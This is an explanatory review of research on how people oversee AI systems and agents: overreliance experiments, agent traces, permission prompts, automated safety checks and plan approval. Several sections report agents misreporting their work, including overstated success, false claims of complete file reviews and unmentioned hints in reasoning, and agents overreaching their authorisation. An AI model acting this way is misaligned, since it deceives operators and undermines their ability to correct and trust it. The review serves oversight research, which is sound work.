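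Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, highlighting the words behind its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing the confidence figure. Most people could spot the AI's errors in that task on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less. The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Making someone doubt an answer is not enough if they can't find a better one.

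### Explanations that make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong answers because checking is too much work. Reading an argument about a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering the question. If an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, people should use it and catch more errors.

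Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted the route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the error.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced these mistakes and raised overall accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did no better than the AI's answer alone, because people had to trace every step themselves. Another version turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

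In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. Many experiments have low stakes, so they may exaggerate how careless people are. A driver has far more to lose than a participant in a maze study, but can easily forget this after hours of uneventful driving.

The maze results partly answer the objection by Bansal and colleagues, since they show that explanations don't always increase acceptance. But the maze was an unusually favourable case, because people could see the whole map, and a line through a wall proves that the route is wrong. The blue version was even more favourable. To mark where the route broke the rules, the system had to know where that was, and an agent that knew this could have chosen another route.

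The closest equivalent in a car is an explanation that the driver can check against the road. If the display labels a traffic light "green" and the driver can see that it is red, the driver can tell at a glance that the car has misread it. A heat map over the same light gives the driver nothing comparable to check. The label works because it shows what the car has perceived, which is otherwise hard to know, and the driver can easily compare that with the light itself. The label does not help if the car recognises the red light but brakes too late. For that, the display might mark where the car plans to stop, so that the driver can see whether the mark is beyond the line.

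### Designs that make people think first

Another approach keeps the same explanation but changes how people receive it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrows the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to swap, and for what, to cut carbohydrates. The AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

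Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results below are for the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Design that forces thought | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
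| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think made them catch more of the AI's errors, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people agreed with it about 67% of the time if they were forced to think and 72% otherwise. In every 100 decisions, those forced to think rejected about four more wrong suggestions and about four more right ones.

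On the invented road, that exchange would change nothing if failures were mild, but it would be well worth making if they were severe, because a needed intervention then gains 14 times as much as a needless one loses. The designs also did more than make people suspicious. People became somewhat better at telling the AI's right choices from its wrong ones, since the same figures imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, although that is still very low.

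People also found the designs more complex, and across all the designs, those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got the whole task right, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort, but the rest showed no significant improvement.

A car can't make its driver wait 30 seconds or write down a decision before showing what it is doing. Forcing designs like these suit training beforehand, where a driver could decide whether to take over in a paused scene before seeing the car's explanation. They also suit agents that can wait. A developer could list the files a fix should change before reading a software agent's account of it, then compare the list with the files the agent has edited.

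## Can people spot a language-model agent's errors from the record it shows them?

An agent that edits files or browses the web can wait while its operator reads, so time pressure matters much less than it does for a driver. Agents that run on language models also describe their work in ordinary words, and most show their operator a trace, which is a record of their plans, reasoning and actions. An operator who finds a mistake in the trace can correct the agent or take over.

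An agent's mistakes are hard to find in its trace. The agent writes much of the trace itself, so its description of the work can be wrong even where the work is right. A long task may also produce hundreds of entries. And people rarely specify a task completely. Someone who asks what a family would save with annual aquarium passes may not have said which days they would visit, so the agent chooses the days. That choice breaks no instruction, and the operator will notice it only if they realise there was a choice to make.

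### Reading a trace in Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that can use a web browser, run code and edit files. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. While the agent works, one panel lists and describes each action, and the user can collapse a group of actions into a summary. A second panel shows the live browser, which the user can take over at any time. This panel also keeps screenshots of earlier moments, and clicking an icon beside an action brings up the matching one. The agent finishes with an answer and a summary of how it got there.

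In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, as people might when their agent is slow. The researchers counted how often the person and agent together produced a wrong result.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

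In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the child's ticket price when it couldn't find it. This happened in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different fix: the average price, the highest, or weekends only. No redesign of the trace could have given the agent its user's preference.

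Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. With so little at stake, this may have been a sensible use of time, but it means that participants missed some errors because they had a high threshold for intervening, rather than because the trace was unreadable.

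### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers designed three ways of condensing a trace. One was a flowchart that showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Another, the citation design, explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third, the specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used all three to judge whether finished answers were correct. They could look at the full trace at any time.

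| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correctly when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The ranking is tentative. Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. People also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the specification, and they opened the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some of the specification's advantage may have come from that extra reading.

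Still, participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers suggest why a flowchart would do badly. They often said the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For the aquarium, a logical plan would be to look up the passes, look up the day tickets, multiply by four visits and subtract. That plan is fine, but one number is wrong, and a box labelled "look up day tickets" looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. A list of assumptions shows the guess on its own line, where the reader can object to it.

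Many errors of this kind are omissions, such as not opening a second source or not finding a price, which are hard to spot in a list of actions. But participants also struggled when a design cut them off from the process, and one complained that the specification left the context "very torn apart".

### Faster, surer and no better at catching errors

The final interface therefore attached the specification to the trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

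| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply the counts in the second and third rows.)

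The researchers measured these effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), were barely more accurate (g = 0.18), and were more confident when they had missed an error (g = 0.85). With so few participants, the range of plausible values for speed includes zero, and the range for confidence only just excludes it.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people no longer rejected. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers either way, so the result is more discouraging than the gain suggests.

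The ticks may explain the added confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so the interface showed a green tick wherever the agent mistakenly reported meeting a requirement. Checking takes less effort when each requirement is linked to its evidence, which helped people in the large mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but a tick also makes it easy to skip the check. Participants tended to verify the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

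Participants could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden differences between the interfaces that would appear in everyday use, where few people would do this much checking.

### Programmers and silent defects

The operator of a coding agent can run the code as well as read about it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how much this helps. They gave 36 programmers an agent that wrote code for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

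People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed something.

They had not been idle, either. The researchers traced how far people got in 71 tasks with silent defects.

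| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The largest loss comes between the first two rows, where people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would reveal this error. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A programmer would think of that test only if they suspected a problem there, so a useful explanation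 would point out that nobody had tested refunds.

The improvement in the second round seems to reflect both better judgement and more suspicion. People did extra checks about as often (on 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second), but more of the checks addressed the requirements, and people interpreted the results better. They had also seen how their first three solutions turned out, which warned them that the tasks contained traps. Operators at work seldom get such prompt feedback. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

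Careful checking takes time. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they missed it. Suppose five extra minutes would always be enough to find and fix a silent defect, and one piece of code in ten has one. The extra time is then worthwhile only if a missed defect would waste more than 50 minutes later. A defect in a throwaway script may waste less than that, in which case accepting the code after a glance would be the right decision.

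Across the whole experiment, people were about equally good at fixing silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people less vigilant, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty (people fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest). The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

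One of the self-ratings was informative, since people rated their own checking as more thorough when they fixed a silent defect than when they missed one (4.14 against 3.49 out of 5). The rating was useful only when compared with the same person's usual ratings, because some people rated themselves highly throughout. An operator may therefore learn more from asking "did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than from asking "am I sure?"

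### When the final report is wrong

Many operators read only the agent's closing report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a developer challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had made the edit it described, so a developer who checked only that the edit was there would have missed the error.

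Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

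The trace is most useful for checking the agent's report of what it did. If the agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the log has no entry for that file, and a program can find the mismatch. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares logs with reports in this way for several kinds of claim. It achieved a macro-F1 score, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, of 93%. That was about 13 points higher than the same model scored when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector can't help if the agent misunderstood the task but described its work accurately.

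The record often contains evidence of an agent's mistake. In 68 of the runs (72%) that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed, something in the record contradicted the agent's error before any failure showed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In one of the others, an agent verifying a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An operator could have caught the error by reading that line, but would have had to know which line to read.

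### Stepping through the work with PISTA

Another response to long traces is to involve the operator while the agent is working. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains what it did and why, and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user only has to check it once. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

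Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the agent without these features. That version made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems noticed per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Average length of an instruction | 28 words | 13 words |

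People understood the agent's work better with PISTA (p = 0.015 for their explanations) and felt more in control, but the resulting spreadsheets were hardly any better. The figure for problems noticed includes some that PISTA pointed out, and the difference is small for a study of 16 people. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in the work instead of reviewing it afterwards. Their results support this for understanding and sense of ownership, but not yet for the quality of the outcome.

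PISTA's clearer benefit is making it easier to intervene. People hesitated to ask the ordinary agent for a correction because it might redo everything and break parts that were already right. With PISTA, they could change one step and go back if they didn't like the result. Making intervention easier lowers c in the takeover rule, so smaller mistakes become worth correcting. But one participant said they didn't need to check as thoroughly because they trusted PISTA more, and only six of the 16 used the display of formulas.

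### Picking out the choices that matter

When an agent works for hours, it becomes impractical for the operator to step through the whole trace. A second AI model could read it instead and show the operator only the agent's consequential choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench to test how well models do this. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The monitoring model reads each session up to the objection and must identify, with evidence, the decision the user should have checked. In one example, the agent's clean-up of a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

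The sessions are long, and monitors, like people, do worse on longer ones. Averaged over three models, the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest. The researchers therefore reorganised the record before the monitor read it, grouping entries by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it replied, keeping related activities together, and linking everything to the original text. This raised the share for all eight models tested by 3 to 12 percentage points, though the best still reached only 61%. These rates ignore false alarms, so a monitor that listed twenty doubtful choices could get credit for including the right one and still waste the operator's time.

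Sun and colleagues also tried the method inside a coding agent on five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a stored response. The agent told the user that it had never confirmed a live connection when the review was added, but not otherwise. These cases show choices that a user would want to hear about, but nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions with such a list than with an ordinary trace.

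A monitor that reported every error would interrupt too often. *When to Intervene?* (2026) recorded 1,403 errors by agents that browsed the web and edited documents, and the agents later corrected 725 of them without help. Intervening in those cases might have saved some time, but often not enough to justify the interruption. Deciding how often to interrupt is a separate problem from spotting errors, and it also arises with the permission prompts that many agents show before risky actions.

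### Does the displayed reasoning drive the action?

Many traces include the agent's reasoning, the text the model writes before it acts. If that text did not influence the action, it could mislead even a careful reader.

Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Chen and others found in 2025 that when models used a hint to reach an answer, their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases, according to *Mind the GAP* (2026). An operator who read only the reasoning would usually not have known about the hint.

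Other experiments show that reasoning directly controls an agent's actions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small models move files while background events locked and unlocked the files. The agents had to work out from the history which files were locked. One model tried to move or delete a locked file in 23% of its attempts when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned first. When the researchers replaced the agents' reasoning with text written for a history in which one lock was different, the agents followed the replacement even though their own history contradicted it.

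These findings are compatible, because a task with several steps may force the model to work through them in the text, whereas a hint can affect the answer without appearing there. If so, an agent's written reasoning is a better guide to how it tracked a complicated situation than to what biased it. But the lock experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones, which might need less written reasoning for the same task.

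Agents can also reason well and then decide badly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in simulations with several agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. An operator would then predict an agent's next action better from its stated decision than from its reasoning, and could not assume the decision was right because the reasoning was sound.

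People are also poor at identifying which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

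The test was harder than anything an operator has to do, and somewhat different. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The right answer was an earlier instruction the model had written to break the problem down. The earlier sentence that gives the distance is a natural choice, but the model didn't need it because the distance was also in the original question. An operator needs to notice when a sentence is false or something is missing, but doesn't need to know why the model phrased a sentence as it did.

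People aren't very good at spotting a language-model agent's errors from the record it shows them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who looked for flaws in chains of reasoning had the most trouble with omissions. When they missed a flaw, they trusted the model about as much as when there was none. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had an important piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. Showing them the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with its recommendation from 77.3% to about 81.5%.

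Reasoning can still help when it contains a claim that the operator can check. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was subscribing to a content creator on a manipulative web page and ticked a box agreeing to personalised advertising because it believed the subscription required this. An operator who read that reason could have seen from the page that the box was optional, whether or not it fully explained the agent's action. In the paper's experiments, human supervision helped agents avoid such traps, but it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

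## Does asking the operator less often lead to better decisions?

Few operators can read a long trace in full, so many agents also stop and ask for a decision. Some ask permission before every action that might do harm, such as running a command or deleting a file. Others present a plan for the whole task and ask for approval once. An agent can also run without asking while the operator watches and interrupts if something looks wrong.

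Asking the operator less often saves time and may leave them more attention for the remaining questions. But each question the agent skips is one less chance for the operator to prevent a mistake.

### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users for permission before running commands unless they had changed its settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each command carefully for ten seconds always reveals the danger, the operator spends about 2.8 hours reading for each dangerous command caught.

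Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle such requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, an effect known as approval fatigue. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are, so the real figures could be worse. More than three quarters, however, said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

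The prompts also explain little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had switched off approval, and in 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. A prompt that listed the files the command would delete and showed whether a backup existed would help the operator decide whether to approve it.

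### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, a language model that decides whether to block an action.

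| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

(Anthropic's totals imply the counts of 137 and 110.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. The testers would also have been a poor backup for the check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

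This is strong evidence that people who click through dozens of prompts miss obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about how well they can judge a command, because the comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If the testers refused about 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8. The later decline might then reflect only a higher threshold for refusing. If d′ stayed the same while refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%, refusals of harmless ones would fall from about 4% to under 1%.

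The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had less to lose than a developer on a real project. Anthropic did not vary the explanation in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a clearer explanation would have helped.

### What the automated check can and cannot replace

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its staff were using, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. A quick first filter on its own missed only 6.6% of those 52 but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic added a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the filter flags. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user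 who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might not have meant that the agent could overwrite the project's history.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the check into a bad decision. When the check was also given the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, it did worse on the 52 cases. Anthropic added both at once, so the explanations may not have caused the decline, but the result is a reason not to assume that a supervisor always benefits from an agent's explanations.

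Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, but some outside observers agree with its conclusion. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation does not make people behave safely, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

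Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Given how poorly the testers did, this is good advice only if people judge better when they have fewer actions to review.

### Fewer prompts for the same actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the person had set, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

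One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model filters | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
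| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The filter nearly halved the number of prompts without making people better at catching overreach. People with the filter saw ten prompts, seven of them for actions nobody had requested, and approved 46% of those seven. They completed slightly more of the necessary actions than people who saw everything (96.9% against 94.1%). The d′ was about 2.0 for the person and the filter together and 1.8 for people who saw everything. This is a small difference for groups of 44 and 34.

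The session lasted about 11 minutes, so people had little fatigue for the filter to relieve. The filter might help more over a full working day. People may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Of those who saw every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought the call was a good idea.

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked. Some of those most likely to refuse had chosen "never" and so got no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain the low share of actions blocked (39.6%), because that figure includes everything "never" stopped. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, but found a similar result among those assigned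 at random. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, despite the difference in protection.

### Approving a plan

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes abstract plans as among the most informative things agents ask people to approve, and single commands as among the least. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts.

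People may reject plans more often than commands because plans need changing more often, rather than because they read plans more carefully. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for an improvement, such as an extra test. Plans also contain many choices. If each plan contained 16, and users objected to each choice with the same 3% probability as to a command, they would reject about 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully.

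*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning helps them trust an agent appropriately. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent that first wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

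The table shows how often people who could correct neither the plan nor the actions trusted each plan, and how often the agent succeeded. The last column is for people who could correct the actions but not the plan.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded alone | Succeeded with actions supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 72% |
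| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 42% |
| Changing an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% |

(He and colleagues report how often trust matched the plan's quality, which implies the figures in the third column.)

People trusted nearly every plan, whether or not it worked. The plan for the currency exchanges put both transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions, but few people noticed the problem. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because their structure was clear and logical. This fits the Magentic-UI studies, where a sensible plan could still hide a wrong number.

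Letting people edit the plans did not calibrate their trust. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated when people trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time in every group, about what someone would score by trusting every plan, since half the original plans were flawed. Among individual tasks, editing had a significant effect only on the alarm task, where it made calibration worse.

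This measure has its own weakness. It counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent usually completed the payment correctly, and trusting the Japan plan as correct, although the agent almost always went on to choose an unsuitable itinerary. An operator can't tell from a sound plan whether the agent will carry it out properly.

Editing the plans had mixed effects. It improved the currency plan, and up to 13% of attempts then succeeded. But on average, people worsened all three plans that were already sound, and the success rate for the alarm fell from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the edited plan alone. Supervising the agent's actions helped more consistently once He and colleagues excluded the plans that people had made worse, though the gain was significant only for the trip to Japan. Both editing and supervising increased people's workload and lowered their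 confidence.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and a newer model would be unlikely to skip a transaction because of how somebody numbered the steps. The participants also worked on tasks the researchers had written, whereas a developer reading a plan for their own project knows what they want and can notice when the plan leaves it out. So the experiment is better evidence that people accept plausible plans than that plan approval is useless.

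### Letting the agent run while watching

Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new users to stop approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

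Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with sharper instincts for when that is necessary. This would mean that experience gives people a better mental model of the agent. But someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it starts. Experienced users may simply have moved their supervision from before an action to after it has begun.

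By a rough calculation, the second explanation could account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users refuse 3% of prompts and a turn contains ten prompts. About a quarter of manually approved turns would then include a refusal, and moving another fifth of sessions to automatic approval would remove refusals from about 5% of all turns, slightly more than the four-point rise in interruptions. With only two prompts per turn, it would remove refusals from about 1% of turns, and experienced users would be intervening more often overall.

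The reasons for interrupting don't settle the matter either.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
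| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most about a third of the interruptions were clearly corrections, and even these include cases where the agent lacked information. Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who give up after 20. To show that experience improves judgement, researchers would need to know how many interruptions were necessary and how many mistakes people let pass, but the field data include neither.

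Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent improved over those months, so staff may have needed to intervene less.

Watching an agent well is also difficult. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten of them often watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But they mostly found the traces illegible and felt they were wasting time, while those who switched to other work lost track of the task. The researchers built a side panel that points out decisions the agent has made without being told. In a test with 16 people, the panel kept them more involved and helped them notice gaps in their own instructions, but it increased their mental workload.

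Clarifying questions avoid some of these problems. A question such as "which of these two approaches do you want?" can't be answered with a reflexive "yes", and it can bring out a preference the user never stated. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But an agent can only ask about choices it recognises as uncertain, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

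### Predicting when the operator would step in

PlowPilot, a browser extension from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asks the user only when a model predicts that they would intervene. Its developers first recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an agent that they could pause or take over from at any time. They then trained models to decide whether to ask the user or continue, based on the history of the task, the current page and the agent's proposed action.

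Training raised the share of steps that the models classified correctly by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the untrained models had done very badly, one of them because it asked at almost every step. The best trained model was right on 85.3% of steps. A program that never asks gets the same score, because people intervened in only about one step in seven.

| Model | Times it asked, in 251 steps | Interventions predicted, out of 37 |
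|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 |
| Best trained model | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained for this | 67 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained for this | 75 | 16 |

(The published rates imply these counts.)

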